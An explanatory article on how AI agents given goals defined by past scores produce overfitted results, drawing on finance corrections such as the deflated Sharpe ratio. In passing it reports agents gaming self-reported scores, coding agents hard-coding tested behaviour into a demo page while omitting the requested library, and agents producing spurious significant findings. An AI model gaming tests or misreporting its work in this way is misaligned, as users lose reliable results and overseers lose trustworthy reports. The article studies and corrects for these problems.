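# Setting goals for AI agents by past performance scores: selection bias, overfitting and the corrections from finance

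## What does it mean to set an agent a goal by past performance?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can run code, read the results and choose its next step without waiting for a person. People who give such an agent a goal often state it as a score on data that already exist: the accuracy of a model on a set of labelled examples, the p-value of an effect in a survey, the return on an investment. Researchers in finance have studied goals of this sort for decades. They can test a trading idea on old prices in seconds, but they have to wait years to learn whether it makes money. A typical instruction from that field would be:

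"Find me a trading strategy with a Sharpe ratio above 1.5 over the last five years."

An agent can fully meet a goal defined by past performance, without any bug or deceit, and still deliver a strategy that earns nothing from the next day on.

### The terms of the instruction

A trading strategy is a rule for what to buy and sell, and when. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a popular family of such rules, in which a trader owns a share whenever its average price over the last m days is above its average over a longer stretch of n days. The agent tests a rule like this with a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed on historical data.

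The backtest yields a series of returns, and the Sharpe ratio condenses them into one number: the mean return above the risk-free rate (what a government note would have paid), divided by the standard deviation of returns. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those excess returns per period, and there are q periods in a year, the annual figure is

Sharpe ratio = (μ / σ) × √q

A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by an average of 0.06% a day, with a daily standard deviation of 0.63%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.5, assuming 252 trading days. That is a demanding target, since in Gençay (2026), *What survives honest evaluation?*, an index fund that holds the S&P 500 scores 0.98 for 2017–2021 and 0.67 for 2022–2025. Five years of returns also give only a rough estimate of the ratio.

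The moving-average rule doesn't specify the values of m and n. Ten values of m and eight of n make eighty versions, and each version the agent scores is a trial, whether or not the agent reports it. Multiple testing is running many trials on the same data, so that some look good by chance. Selection bias is the amount by which the best of those noisy scores overstates the true value of the version that received it.

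Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the effect on prices with no pattern. They generated 1,000 days of a random walk, a series in which past moves carry no information about the next one, and searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule. The versions differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss that triggers an exit and the direction of the bet. The best version entered on the eleventh business day of the month, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. By a standard significance test, the chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero was less than 1%. That result was misleading because the test did not adjust for the other 8,799 trials. The search had overfitted by choosing a rule that fit chance features of the data used to score it. Such a rule does worse on new data.

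Data are in-sample if someone used them to build or choose a candidate, and out-of-sample otherwise. The usual precaution is to set aside some data, called a holdout, and judge the candidate on it after the choice. The instruction above doesn't allow for a holdout. If the threshold applies to the last five years, the agent must score its candidates on all five to know whether it has finished. Suppose it reserves the final year, picks a strategy, and then finds that the strategy scores only 1.3 over the whole period. It has failed under the instruction, and the obvious next step is to keep searching, now using the final year's data as well.

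Even if an analyst never used her holdout data to develop a strategy, that is hard to prove to anyone else, because she had the full data all along. Bailey and colleagues single out Leinweber and Sisk, who avoided this problem by presenting their strategy at a conference and promising to report its results six months later, on prices that did not yet exist.

### What the user says and what the user wants

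The user has asked for a score on past data because that is all she can measure, but she wants good returns from now on. A later paper, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), splits a winning strategy's score into genuine edge, which tends to repeat on data the search did not use, and selection luck, which does not. A strategy that clears 1.5 mostly by luck fulfils her instruction as well as one that clears it by edge.

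Requiring the strategy to pass an overfitting test as well does not fix this, because the agent can search for a strategy that passes the test too. Bailey and colleagues consider this case with a human in the agent's place. Her employer tells her to find a strategy with a Sharpe ratio above 2.0 that also passes a standard overfitting test with a 5% false positive rate. After about twenty trials, she should expect one specification to pass the test by chance. The added condition fails for the same reason as the original one, which is that it doesn't account for the number of earlier attempts.

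### Where selection enters

Selection can begin before the agent does anything. The user picked the Sharpe ratio, the threshold of 1.5 and the five-year window after living through the period in question, and nobody logs such choices as trials. A five-year window ending in December 2026 leaves out the market crash of March 2020, which a seven-year window would include, though she may not have had this in mind. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018) write in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* that "we are all data miners", if only because a particular history has shaped what each of us believes.

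The agent then searches for a strategy that meets the goal. In the first of Gençay's two papers, a language model built strategies from standard indicators and saw their results only for 2017–2021. The best of 102 recorded trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over that period, enough to satisfy our user, but the same strategy's ratio was only 0.18 over 2022–2025.

Selection can also happen after the agent has answered. A user who dislikes the result can reword the request or switch models, run the task again and keep whichever answer looks best. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a researcher who uses a language model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after an intervention. The first prompt shows no effect, so she changes the wording, the output format and the model's randomness setting until one configuration gives a significant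 result.

This last layer is hard to correct for. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measures an agent's selection by replaying it on altered versions of the data, but has to assume that the user fixed the prompt in advance, because nobody can reset and replay the user. The number of trials is also easy to undercount. If a user runs an agent five times, with a hundred trials per run, and keeps the best answer, the search has used five hundred trials, but the record attached to that answer shows only a hundred. A trial ledger, which is a complete record of every candidate a search has scored, therefore has to cover all five runs.

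### What an agent changes

Analysts were trying several strategies and showing the best one long before AI. Agents differ partly in how many they can try. An agent that proposes, tests and revises strategies in a loop can run a hundred trials before showing the user a single score, with no sign of the other ninety-nine.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. Some staff asked it whether there was any seven-day period in which their version came out significantly better. Checking every window and every metric would once have taken an analyst hours, which limited how much people could search. The agent answers in seconds, and every further check is another chance of a false positive.

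An agent's score can mislead even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that when an analyst, human or machine, diligently inspects the data, tries alternatives and revises the analysis in light of the results, the final choice depends on the same data used to compute the p-value. Bailey and colleagues make a similar point about finance, where they think most people sincerely believe in their backtests. Questioning an agent about its honesty, or training it never to lie, would therefore leave most of the problem in place. However, software can automatically record every trial, which human analysts have rarely done. Gençay's system does this by sending each candidate through a single evaluation step that writes to the ledger.

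### Four reasons why a high score may not last

Most of the work in finance addresses luck in selection. Arnott and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of buying every New York Stock Exchange company whose ticker symbol has S as its third letter and betting against every company with U in that place. From 1963 to 2015 this strategy earned nearly 6% a year beyond what market exposure would explain, and it gained almost 50% during the financial crisis. It did better in 1989–2015 than in 1963–1988, so the second half would have seemed to confirm it to an analyst who had found it in the first. With thousands of letter combinations to choose from, some will do well in both halves by chance.

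Leakage is the use of information that would not have been available when the decision was made. Gençay tested an extreme case, a signal containing the next day's return, and got a Sharpe ratio of about 35, which passed the statistical corrections for luck. Milder forms are easy to introduce. For example, a backtest that starts from a list of today's large companies leaves out many that shrank or went bankrupt during the test period. Gençay acknowledges that his own list of stocks has this flaw.

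Sometimes the pattern was real and the world changed. Investors read about a profitable anomaly, trade on it, and compete the profit away. For eight of the most popular factors (traits investors use to sort stocks, such as a low price relative to company assets), Arnott and colleagues cite an average return of 5.8% a year before publication and 2.4% after. It is unclear how much of that drop came from competition, since some of the 5.8% may have been luck. Bailey and colleagues are suspicious of this explanation in general. When a seasonal trading rule stops working, quite possibly the effect never existed, though people like to say that the market found out about it.

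Finally, the metric may never have measured what the user wanted. The economics blog Econbrowser describes Capital Decimation Partners, a hypothetical fund invented by Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT. It would have beaten the S&P 500 by a wide margin over 1992–1999 and made money every year. The fund sold insurance against steep falls in the stock market, which brings in steady premiums until the market falls steeply. Its smooth returns weren't due to luck and would have continued for as long as markets stayed calm. But the Sharpe ratio measures risk by how much returns varied in the sample, so it doesn't count the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

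In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library. In twelve of the eighteen runs, the agents could check their work against 222 behavioural tests, and eleven of those twelve runs scored 221 or 222. In seven of those eleven, at least part of the requested library was missing or unused, because the agent had written the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page on which the tests ran. The tests were fair and the agents really passed them. Counting the agents' attempts would not have revealed these gaps.

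The corrections from finance mainly adjust for luck. The best known, the deflated Sharpe ratio, estimates the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds zero, after allowing for the number of trials, the length of the record and the shape of the return distribution. It assumes that the backtests used only information available at the time and that the Sharpe ratio is the right goal, and it can't predict changes in the market.

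### Goodhart's law

The saying "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" covers much of this. The idea goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised this wording in 1997. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells the standard illustration from French-colonial Hanoi, where the government paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so that they would breed.

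The rat catchers gamed the measure, but Goodhart's law also applies when nobody does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is whatever else affects the score. Picking the highest M favours a high ξ as well as a high G. They count overfitting as an instance of the law.

Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), call this version regressional Goodhart, one of their four mechanisms, and illustrate it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Taller players do tend to be better, but the tallest are usually not better by as much as their height would suggest. Demski and Garrabrant consider this the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can show how far to discount a noisy score. That is fair in principle, but the discount depends on how noisy the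 scores are and how many candidates competed, and the user of an agent often knows neither.

### The same instruction outside trading

A machine learning engineer might tell an agent to "train a model that gets at least 90% on the validation set," a batch of examples kept apart from training and used to compare models. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the loop that follows. The agent edits its training script, trains a model, asks for its validation score and decides what to try next. At the end, it reports the best model with its score. The engineer wants a model that is accurate on cases nobody has collected yet, but each query is a trial, and after enough of them the agent may have tuned its model to the validation examples.

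*AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions for agents. Choosing the final submission by its score on the hidden test data raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points over choosing by validation score. A real contestant could never choose this way. Reuse of the validation set explains only part of the gap, because agents also gamed scores that they reported themselves.

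A social scientist might tell an agent, "Find me one significant result in this data set." Here the score is a p-value, the threshold is usually 0.05, and the trials are the outcomes, subgroups and statistical models that the agent tries. The scientist wants an effect that exists in the population and would turn up again in a new sample. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents a request of this kind on simulated data that contained no effects, the agents returned a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time.

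## How high a score does luck produce, and how do the corrections remove it?

Suppose every strategy our user's agent tries is worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The agent will still find one with a good score. The expected best score depends on the length of the record and the number of trials, and we can calculate it before running any backtests.

### How well five years of returns measure a Sharpe ratio

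Another five years in the same market would have given the same strategy a different Sharpe ratio. If returns are independent and normally distributed, the variance of the annual estimate, which Bailey and colleagues take from earlier work by Andrew Lo, is

(1 + SR² / 2q) / T

where SR is the true annual Sharpe ratio, q is the number of returns per year and T is the number of years. With daily data the term containing q hardly matters, since even at a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 it adds less than half a percent. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimation error, is therefore close to 1/√T. That is 1 for a one-year record and 0.45 for a five-year record. Hourly prices would barely help, because they add returns without adding years.

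Errors of this size make skill hard to prove. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* estimates the long-run Sharpe ratio of the US stock market at 0.64, with a standard error of 0.10. Getting the error that low takes about a century of data. On a five-year record, 0.64 is only 1.4 standard errors above zero, so an analyst with only that record couldn't rule out that US stocks earn no more than government notes.

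Comparing two strategies is even harder. O'Connor argues in *Econ Journal Watch* that many academic studies have ignored the low statistical power of such comparisons, and that when power is low, the best estimators do no better than a random number generator. If an agent's returns over 2017–2021 were unrelated to the index fund's, the gap between the agent's score of 1.5 and the fund's 0.98 would be less than one standard error.

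An estimate's t-ratio is the number of standard errors between it and zero. Here it equals the annual Sharpe ratio times √T, so our user's target of 1.5 over five years corresponds to a t-ratio of 3.35. That would be strong evidence of skill if nobody had selected the strategy from a larger set.

### The best of many worthless trials

Each worthless trial is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√T. Bailey and colleagues derive the expected best of N independent draws from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima. Take draws from a standard normal distribution, whose standard deviation is 1. If one subtracts a constant α from the largest of N draws and divides by a constant β, the result approaches a known distribution, the Gumbel, as N grows. The constants are

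α = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and β = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) − α

The mean of the Gumbel distribution is γ, so the expected maximum is about α + γβ, or

K(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the level that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The letter e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. For 100 trials, K is 2.53, a weighted average of 2.33, which one draw in 100 exceeds, and 2.68, which one draw in 272 exceeds. The expected best Sharpe ratio is K(N) times the standard error, or K(N)/√T.

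| Independent worthless trials | K(N) | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years | Chance that at least one exceeds 1.5 | Years needed to hold the expected best to 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.4% | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 2% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 4% | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 33% | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 98% | 14.9 |

The best of a thousand worthless strategies almost meets our user's target on average, and about one such search in three finds a strategy that exceeds it. The first few trials raise the expected best score the most. Ten trials give an expected best of 0.70, which is above the US market's long-run figure, while going from 100 trials to 1,000 adds only 0.32.

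The last column is the minimum backtest length of Bailey and colleagues. They solve the same formula for T. If S is the highest score that one is willing to get from luck on average, the record must last at least

(K(N) / S)² years

With S set at 1.0, five years of data allow at most 45 independent trials, and two years allow seven. Bailey and colleagues also offer a simpler upper bound on the minimum length, 2 ln(N)/S², which gives 7.6 years for 45 trials instead of five. They call the minimum length a necessary but not sufficient condition. At exactly that length, the best of the worthless strategies still scores S on average.

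A similarly named quantity, the minimum track record length, is how long a record one strategy needs before its own score differs significantly from zero. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) warns against confusing the two, because the minimum track record length doesn't account for the number of trials. At the 5% level, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 needs 1.2 years, and one with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs almost 11. A user who checked only this figure would think five years was ample for a Sharpe ratio of 1.5, however many strategies had been tried.

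### The probabilistic and deflated Sharpe ratios

Real returns are rarely normal. Many strategies make small gains most of the time and occasionally lose a lot, which gives them negative skewness (a long tail on the side of losses) and high kurtosis (more extreme days than a normal distribution would have). The probabilistic Sharpe ratio allows for both. It measures how confidently a record shows that the true ratio exceeds a chosen benchmark SR\*. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, give it as

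PSR(SR\*) = Φ [ (SR − SR\*) √(n − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + ((k − 1)/4)·SR²) ]

Here SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily data), n is the number of returns, s is their skewness and k is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Φ converts the result into a probability. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both enlarge the denominator, so the same Sharpe ratio is weaker evidence. But the formula can use only the skewness in the sample, and a fund that sells insurance against crashes, like Andrew Lo's hypothetical one, shows little negative skewness until a crash comes.

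Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this into a correction for search by raising the benchmark from zero to the score that luck would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = √V × K(N)

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio with SR₀ as its benchmark, and it usually has to exceed 0.95.

Suppose an agent runs 100 independent trials and returns the best strategy, which has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years and near-normal returns. If the trials' scores vary only by luck, their variance V is 1/5 in annual terms and the benchmark SR₀ is 1.13. The strategy's score is 0.37 above the benchmark, or 0.82 standard errors. This gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of about 0.79, so the strategy fails. With a benchmark of zero, which ignores the search, the figure would have been above 0.999.

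With near-normal returns the denominator was almost exactly 1. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) works through an example with returns that are far from normal: a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, 100 trials, skewness of −3, kurtosis of 10 and a variance of 0.5 in the Sharpe ratios across trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.90, whereas with normal returns it would have been 0.94.

Both formulas assume that one day's return doesn't help to predict the next. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) drops that assumption and derives an approximation for returns that are both non-normal and serially correlated. If neighbouring returns have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of a zero-skill Sharpe ratio grows by half, and a five-year record is only as informative as about 3.3 years of independent returns. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering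 and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the tendency of turbulent days to cluster. Porcu told KUST Review, a magazine of Khalifa University, that the mistake is to describe the uncertainty in the same way across all market conditions.

### Haircuts and the hurdle of t above 3

Investors have long handled inflated backtests by cutting the reported Sharpe ratio in half. In *Backtesting*, Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu propose replacing this rule of thumb with a calculated cut that depends on the search. The calculation below applies the simplest of their adjustments to our agent's strategy.

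Multiplying the Sharpe ratio of 1.5 by √5 gives a t-ratio of 3.35. A single worthless strategy has a 0.0004 probability of doing at least that well. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this p-value by the number of trials, which gives 0.04 for 100 trials. That corresponds to a t-ratio of 1.75, and dividing by √5 gives a corrected Sharpe ratio of 0.78. The haircut is 48%, so the rule of thumb is about right in this case.

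It would have been badly wrong for other scores, because after the same 100 trials a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 loses only a quarter of its value and a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 loses all of it. The CFA Institute (2016), a professional body for investment analysts, notes this pattern in a digest and adds that the haircut can be expressed as a minimum profit. With 100 trials over five years, a strategy whose returns have a standard deviation of 10% a year must have earned about 14.7% a year above the risk-free rate to be significant at the 5% level. If it had been the only strategy tried, 7.4% would have been enough.

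Harvey and Liu offer two other adjustments. Holm's method treats the best trial exactly as Bonferroni does and is less strict only for the trials ranked below it, so it makes no difference to a user who wants only the best one. The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli method allows some false positives as long as they make up a small share of the strategies that pass.

In 2016, the same two economists and Heqing Zhu asked what t-ratio a newly proposed factor should have to reach, given that other researchers had already tested hundreds of factors on much the same American stock data. They concluded that the conventional threshold of 2 was too lenient and recommended 3. Over five years, a t-ratio above 3 requires a Sharpe ratio above 1.34.

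A fixed t-ratio hurdle of 3 is convenient because the user doesn't have to know how many trials her agent ran, but it also doesn't adjust for that number. It comes from an estimate of how much searching a whole profession had done. If an agent runs 100 independent trials of worthless strategies, the chance that at least one clears the hurdle is 13%, and with 1,000 trials it is 74%. Gençay describes an existing system of investment agents that uses this fixed hurdle to accept candidates, and objects that it doesn't rise as the system runs more trials.

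### How strict should the bar be?

A correction can pass a worthless strategy or reject a good one. The table compares four thresholds on both errors, for 100 independent trials over five years with near-normal returns.

| Bar | Sharpe ratio needed | Chance that 100 worthless trials produce a pass | Chance that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single test at the 5% level | 0.74 | 99% | 72% |
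| t above 3 | 1.34 | 13% | 22% |
| Bonferroni at the 5% level | 1.47 | 5% | 15% |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.95 | 1.87 | 0.15% | 3% |

A true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 is very good, but every threshold that gives real protection against luck rejects such a strategy at least three times in four. Five years of returns don't contain enough information to distinguish a strategy of that quality from the luckiest of 100 worthless ones, and no correction can add that information.

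In the last row, requiring a deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.95 gives a 0.15% risk of a false positive under these conditions, well below the 5% people usually assume. It is also stricter than Bonferroni, so our agent's 1.5 passes Bonferroni but fails the deflated Sharpe ratio. It is this strict because the original formula measures the winner's distance from the expected maximum in units of the standard error of a single Sharpe ratio. The best of 100 scores varies much less from search to search, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 here, compared with 0.45 for a single score.

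The 2026 revision appears to fix this. skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a third-party implementation of the new paper, calculates the deflated Sharpe ratio using the standard deviation of the maximum. With that version, our agent's strategy scores about 0.97 and passes. Software can still get this wrong. In jsharpe (2026), an open-source library for these methods, one function uses the variance of the maximum, and another makes that variance grow with the number of trials, although it shrinks for independent trials. A user who has an agent compute "the deflated Sharpe ratio" should check which formula it used.

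Bonferroni and the deflated Sharpe ratio are meant to control the familywise error rate, the chance that a search yields at least one false positive. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among everything that passes. López de Prado and Lewis advise against using the false discovery rate in finance. They argue that investors never get to spread their money over all the strategies that passed. Investors see only the best of a possibly enormous family, and they lose if it is a false positive. This argument fits our user well because her agent will give her a single strategy. It would fit less well if she had asked for fifty signals to combine.

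They also defend their focus on false positives by arguing that fund managers, who share in the gains but not the losses, will worry about missed opportunities on their own. I don't think this settles how strict the standard should be for a user investing her own money.

She bears the cost of both kinds of error.

None of these figures is the probability that a strategy is worthless, and López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list that misreading among the five most common mistakes with Sharpe ratios. The skills.sh page reproduces their example of a fund with a 24-month record. A 5% test on such a record detects a true annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 only 59% of the time. Suppose that one idea in ten is good. Of 1,000 ideas, 59 of the 100 good ones pass, but so do 45 of the 900 worthless ones, so 43% of the strategies that pass are worthless. Their working paper, *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*,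 adds Bayesian methods that take the proportion of good ideas into account.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu also devised a method that needs no formula for luck. They called it combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, and it tests whether picking the best past score is a good way to choose among these particular candidates. For a five-year search it works like this:

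1. Put the daily returns of every trial in a table, with one column per trial and one row per day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks in date order. Sixteen blocks would each last about four months.
3. Treat eight of the blocks as in-sample and the other eight as out-of-sample. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks from sixteen, and the method goes through all of them.
4. For each split, find the trial with the highest in-sample Sharpe ratio and look up its rank among all the trials out-of-sample.
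5. Count the splits in which that winner ranks below the median. Their share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

If all the trials are noise, the winner's rank in the other half is random, so the result should be around 0.5. *Backtesting and Validation*, a university course chapter, teaches students to reject a strategy when the result is above 0.05.

The method doesn't assume that returns are normal or require an estimate of V, but it measures only relative performance. If every candidate loses money and one reliably loses the least, the probability of overfitting is close to zero. If the candidates are eighty nearly identical versions of a profitable rule, their ranks are mostly noise and the probability is high, even though any of them would be a good choice. Adding many hopeless candidates lowers the median and makes the winner look better.

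An agent that revises its strategies as it goes creates a further problem. By the fiftieth trial, it has seen scores computed on all sixteen blocks and shaped the candidate strategy to suit them. No split of those blocks then gives an out-of-sample test of that candidate, which may do well in both halves for that reason alone.

### How many trials were there?

The other corrections depend on N, which outsiders seldom know. López de Prado and Lewis write that researchers commonly hide, fail to track or underreport their trials, for reasons ranging from negligence to fraud. *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) calls disclosure of the discarded results the key to the problem. If our agent's 1.5 was the best of 500 trials over five runs and the user believes it was the best of 100, she will compute a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.79 instead of the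 correct 0.62.

Counting every trial can set a high benchmark. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) evaluates its trading strategies on 139 days of data, after a search that recorded 545 trials. For one of the strategies, the Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone is 0.26 per day, or more than 4 a year. None of the strategies came near it.

Even a correct count of trials can understate the luck, because K(N) assumes that earlier results don't shape later trials. An agent could score 100 unrelated, worthless signals over five years, reverse the bets that lost money and combine all 100 into a single strategy as its 101st trial. For 101 trials, the formula gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.13, but the combined strategy's expected Sharpe ratio over the same five years is about 3.6.

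Overlap between trials has the opposite effect. A rule that buys on the eleventh of the month and one that buys on the twelfth will hold the same shares most of the time, so the second adds little new luck. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) reports 400 runs that each optimised a monthly trading rule on random prices. Half of the runs searched 55,000 versions of the rule over ten years of simulated data. The best of 55,000 independent trials over ten years would score about 1.35 on average, but the winners across all 400 runs averaged 0.9 in-sample and zero on new data. If 0.9 is typical of the larger searches, 55,000 overlapping versions produced about as much luck as 250 independent ones.

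That smaller figure is the effective number of trials, and there are several ways to estimate it. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) squares the number of trials and divides by the sum of all the squared correlations between them, counting each trial's correlation of 1 with itself. The jsharpe library offers a measure based on the entropy of the correlation matrix's eigenvalues. For 100 trials that all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the first method gives about 4 and the second about 19, while it would actually take about 16 independent trials to produce the same expected best score. Relying on the first method would set the luck benchmark over five years at 0.46 when it should be 0.79.

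López de Prado and Lewis group the trials instead. Their algorithm turns correlations into distances, tries every possible number of clusters and keeps the grouping in which trials are closest to their own cluster and furthest from the others. It then regroups any clusters of below-average quality. The final number of clusters serves as the effective number of trials. In simulations with up to 160 trials, the algorithm frequently found the right number. However, those trials came in distinct blocks, which an agent's successive edits of one strategy may not form.

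### The spread of the scores

V, the variance across trials, matters as much as N, and people discuss it less. The example strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 scored 0.90 and failed. Its V was 0.5, well above the 0.2 that luck alone would produce over five years. With a V of 0.2, the same strategy would have scored 0.99 and passed. The extra variance might come from real differences in skill between the trials, but the formula treats all of it as luck.

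One extreme trial can also inflate the estimate so much that it becomes useless. For this reason, Gençay left his deliberately leaky signal, which had a Sharpe ratio of about 35, out of the ledger. Adding it to 100 ordinary worthless trials would raise the luck benchmark from 1.13 to almost 9, and no strategy without leaked data could pass.

Correlated trials have the opposite problem because their scores bunch together. In *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026), the best of 901 policies for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423. A deflated Sharpe ratio below 0.5 means the policy scored below the luck benchmark, but 0.423 is still high for so weak a score. If the 901 scores had been as spread out as those of independent trials, the deflated Sharpe ratio on a ten-year record would have been about 0.01.

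This makes it easy to correct for overlap twice. If all trials are equally correlated, the overlap already shrinks the measured V by the right amount, so the full trial count gives the right benchmark. Also replacing the count with an effective number sets the benchmark too low. López de Prado and Lewis avoid this double correction by merging each cluster into one strategy and measuring the spread across the merged strategies. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* uses the theoretical variance of a single Sharpe ratio, because most trials in its ledger were scored in other ways, which left no spread of Sharpe ratios to measure.

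An older family of tests needs neither N nor V. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) traces it from Halbert White's Reality Check of 2000, through a more powerful version by Peter Hansen, to a stepwise test by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf, which identifies every strategy that beats the benchmark. These tests shift each trial's returns so that its average advantage over the benchmark is zero, draw random stretches of days to make thousands of artificial histories, and record the best score in each. Each history uses the same days for every trial, which preserves the correlations between trials. The user then checks how often the best score in an artificial history reaches the real winner's score. The computation is slow for very large searches, and it needs the full return series of every trial, including those the agent discarded.

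## When does choosing the best score lead to a worse choice?

The corrections for luck lower the winner's score, but they don't give the user a different strategy. If the other candidates are just as doubtful, the top scorer is still her best option, and her only mistake is expecting it to earn more than it will. In other situations, a different choice would leave her better off.

### The optimizer's curse

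Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased before the choice. If three options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Anyone who picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85, but they lose nothing by picking it, since the other two are also worth zero.

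If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option gets the top estimate 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler published these figures in a 2007 correction, after a reader found an error in their simulation that had produced a disappointment of only 0.22. On five-year records, one standard deviation is a Sharpe ratio of about 0.45, so a user choosing among strategies with true ratios of 0, 0.45 and 0.9 would pick a wrong one about a quarter of the time. But if she knows only the scores, no other rule would find the best one more often.

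The statistician Andrew Gelman worked on a version of the problem independently. In a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, he stresses that a naive estimate of the value of the optimizer's decisions is too optimistic, but the decisions aren't bad. His point about the decisions holds when all the scores are equally noisy and all the candidates come from one population.

### Shrinking the scores

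Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, is Bayesian. The user first writes down a prior, which describes how the true values are spread across candidates, and then how noisy each score is. Bayes' rule combines the two into an estimate for each candidate, and she ranks the candidates by those estimates. If the prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and the score has a normal error with standard deviation σ, then

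estimate = score × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Shrinking the scores can change their order only if σ differs between candidates, because with the same σ they all shrink by the same factor.

Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of the strategies an agent proposes are spread around zero with τ = 0.3, so that about one in 44 exceeds 0.6. The agent offers two strategies, one that scored 1.5 over five years and another that scored 1.2 over twenty. For each, σ² is one divided by the number of years.

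| Record | Score | σ² | Shrinkage factor | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 20 years | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The strategy with the lower score is the better pick, with about an 84% chance of being truly better. The five-year strategy would have needed a score of about 2.5 to be an equally good pick. This reversal doesn't depend on the exact prior, since it holds for any τ below 0.74 when the prior mean is zero.

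The size of the estimates does depend on τ, which a trial ledger helps to estimate. The variance of the scores across independent trials is τ² + σ². If 100 five-year trials have a variance of 0.29, luck accounts for 0.20 and the remaining 0.09 is τ², so τ is 0.30. That figure is rough with only 100 trials. Within one standard error, τ ranges from 0.22 to 0.36, and the estimate for the strategy that scored 1.5 ranges from 0.30 to 0.59. If the trials overlap, their scores bunch together, so subtracting the full 0.20 would make τ too small.

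Unlike the deflated Sharpe ratio, the formula doesn't depend on the number of trials. The prior already makes high true ratios rare, so a strategy that scores 1.5 gets the same discount whether it was the only one tried or the best of a hundred. This is convenient when nobody counted the trials, but the correction is only as good as the prior. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and that picking the best of the shrunken estimates might bring the curse back. With the right prior it doesn't, because each estimate is then the average true value of all candidates with that score and record length. If the prior is too optimistic, the chosen candidate will still tend to fall somewhat short of its estimate.

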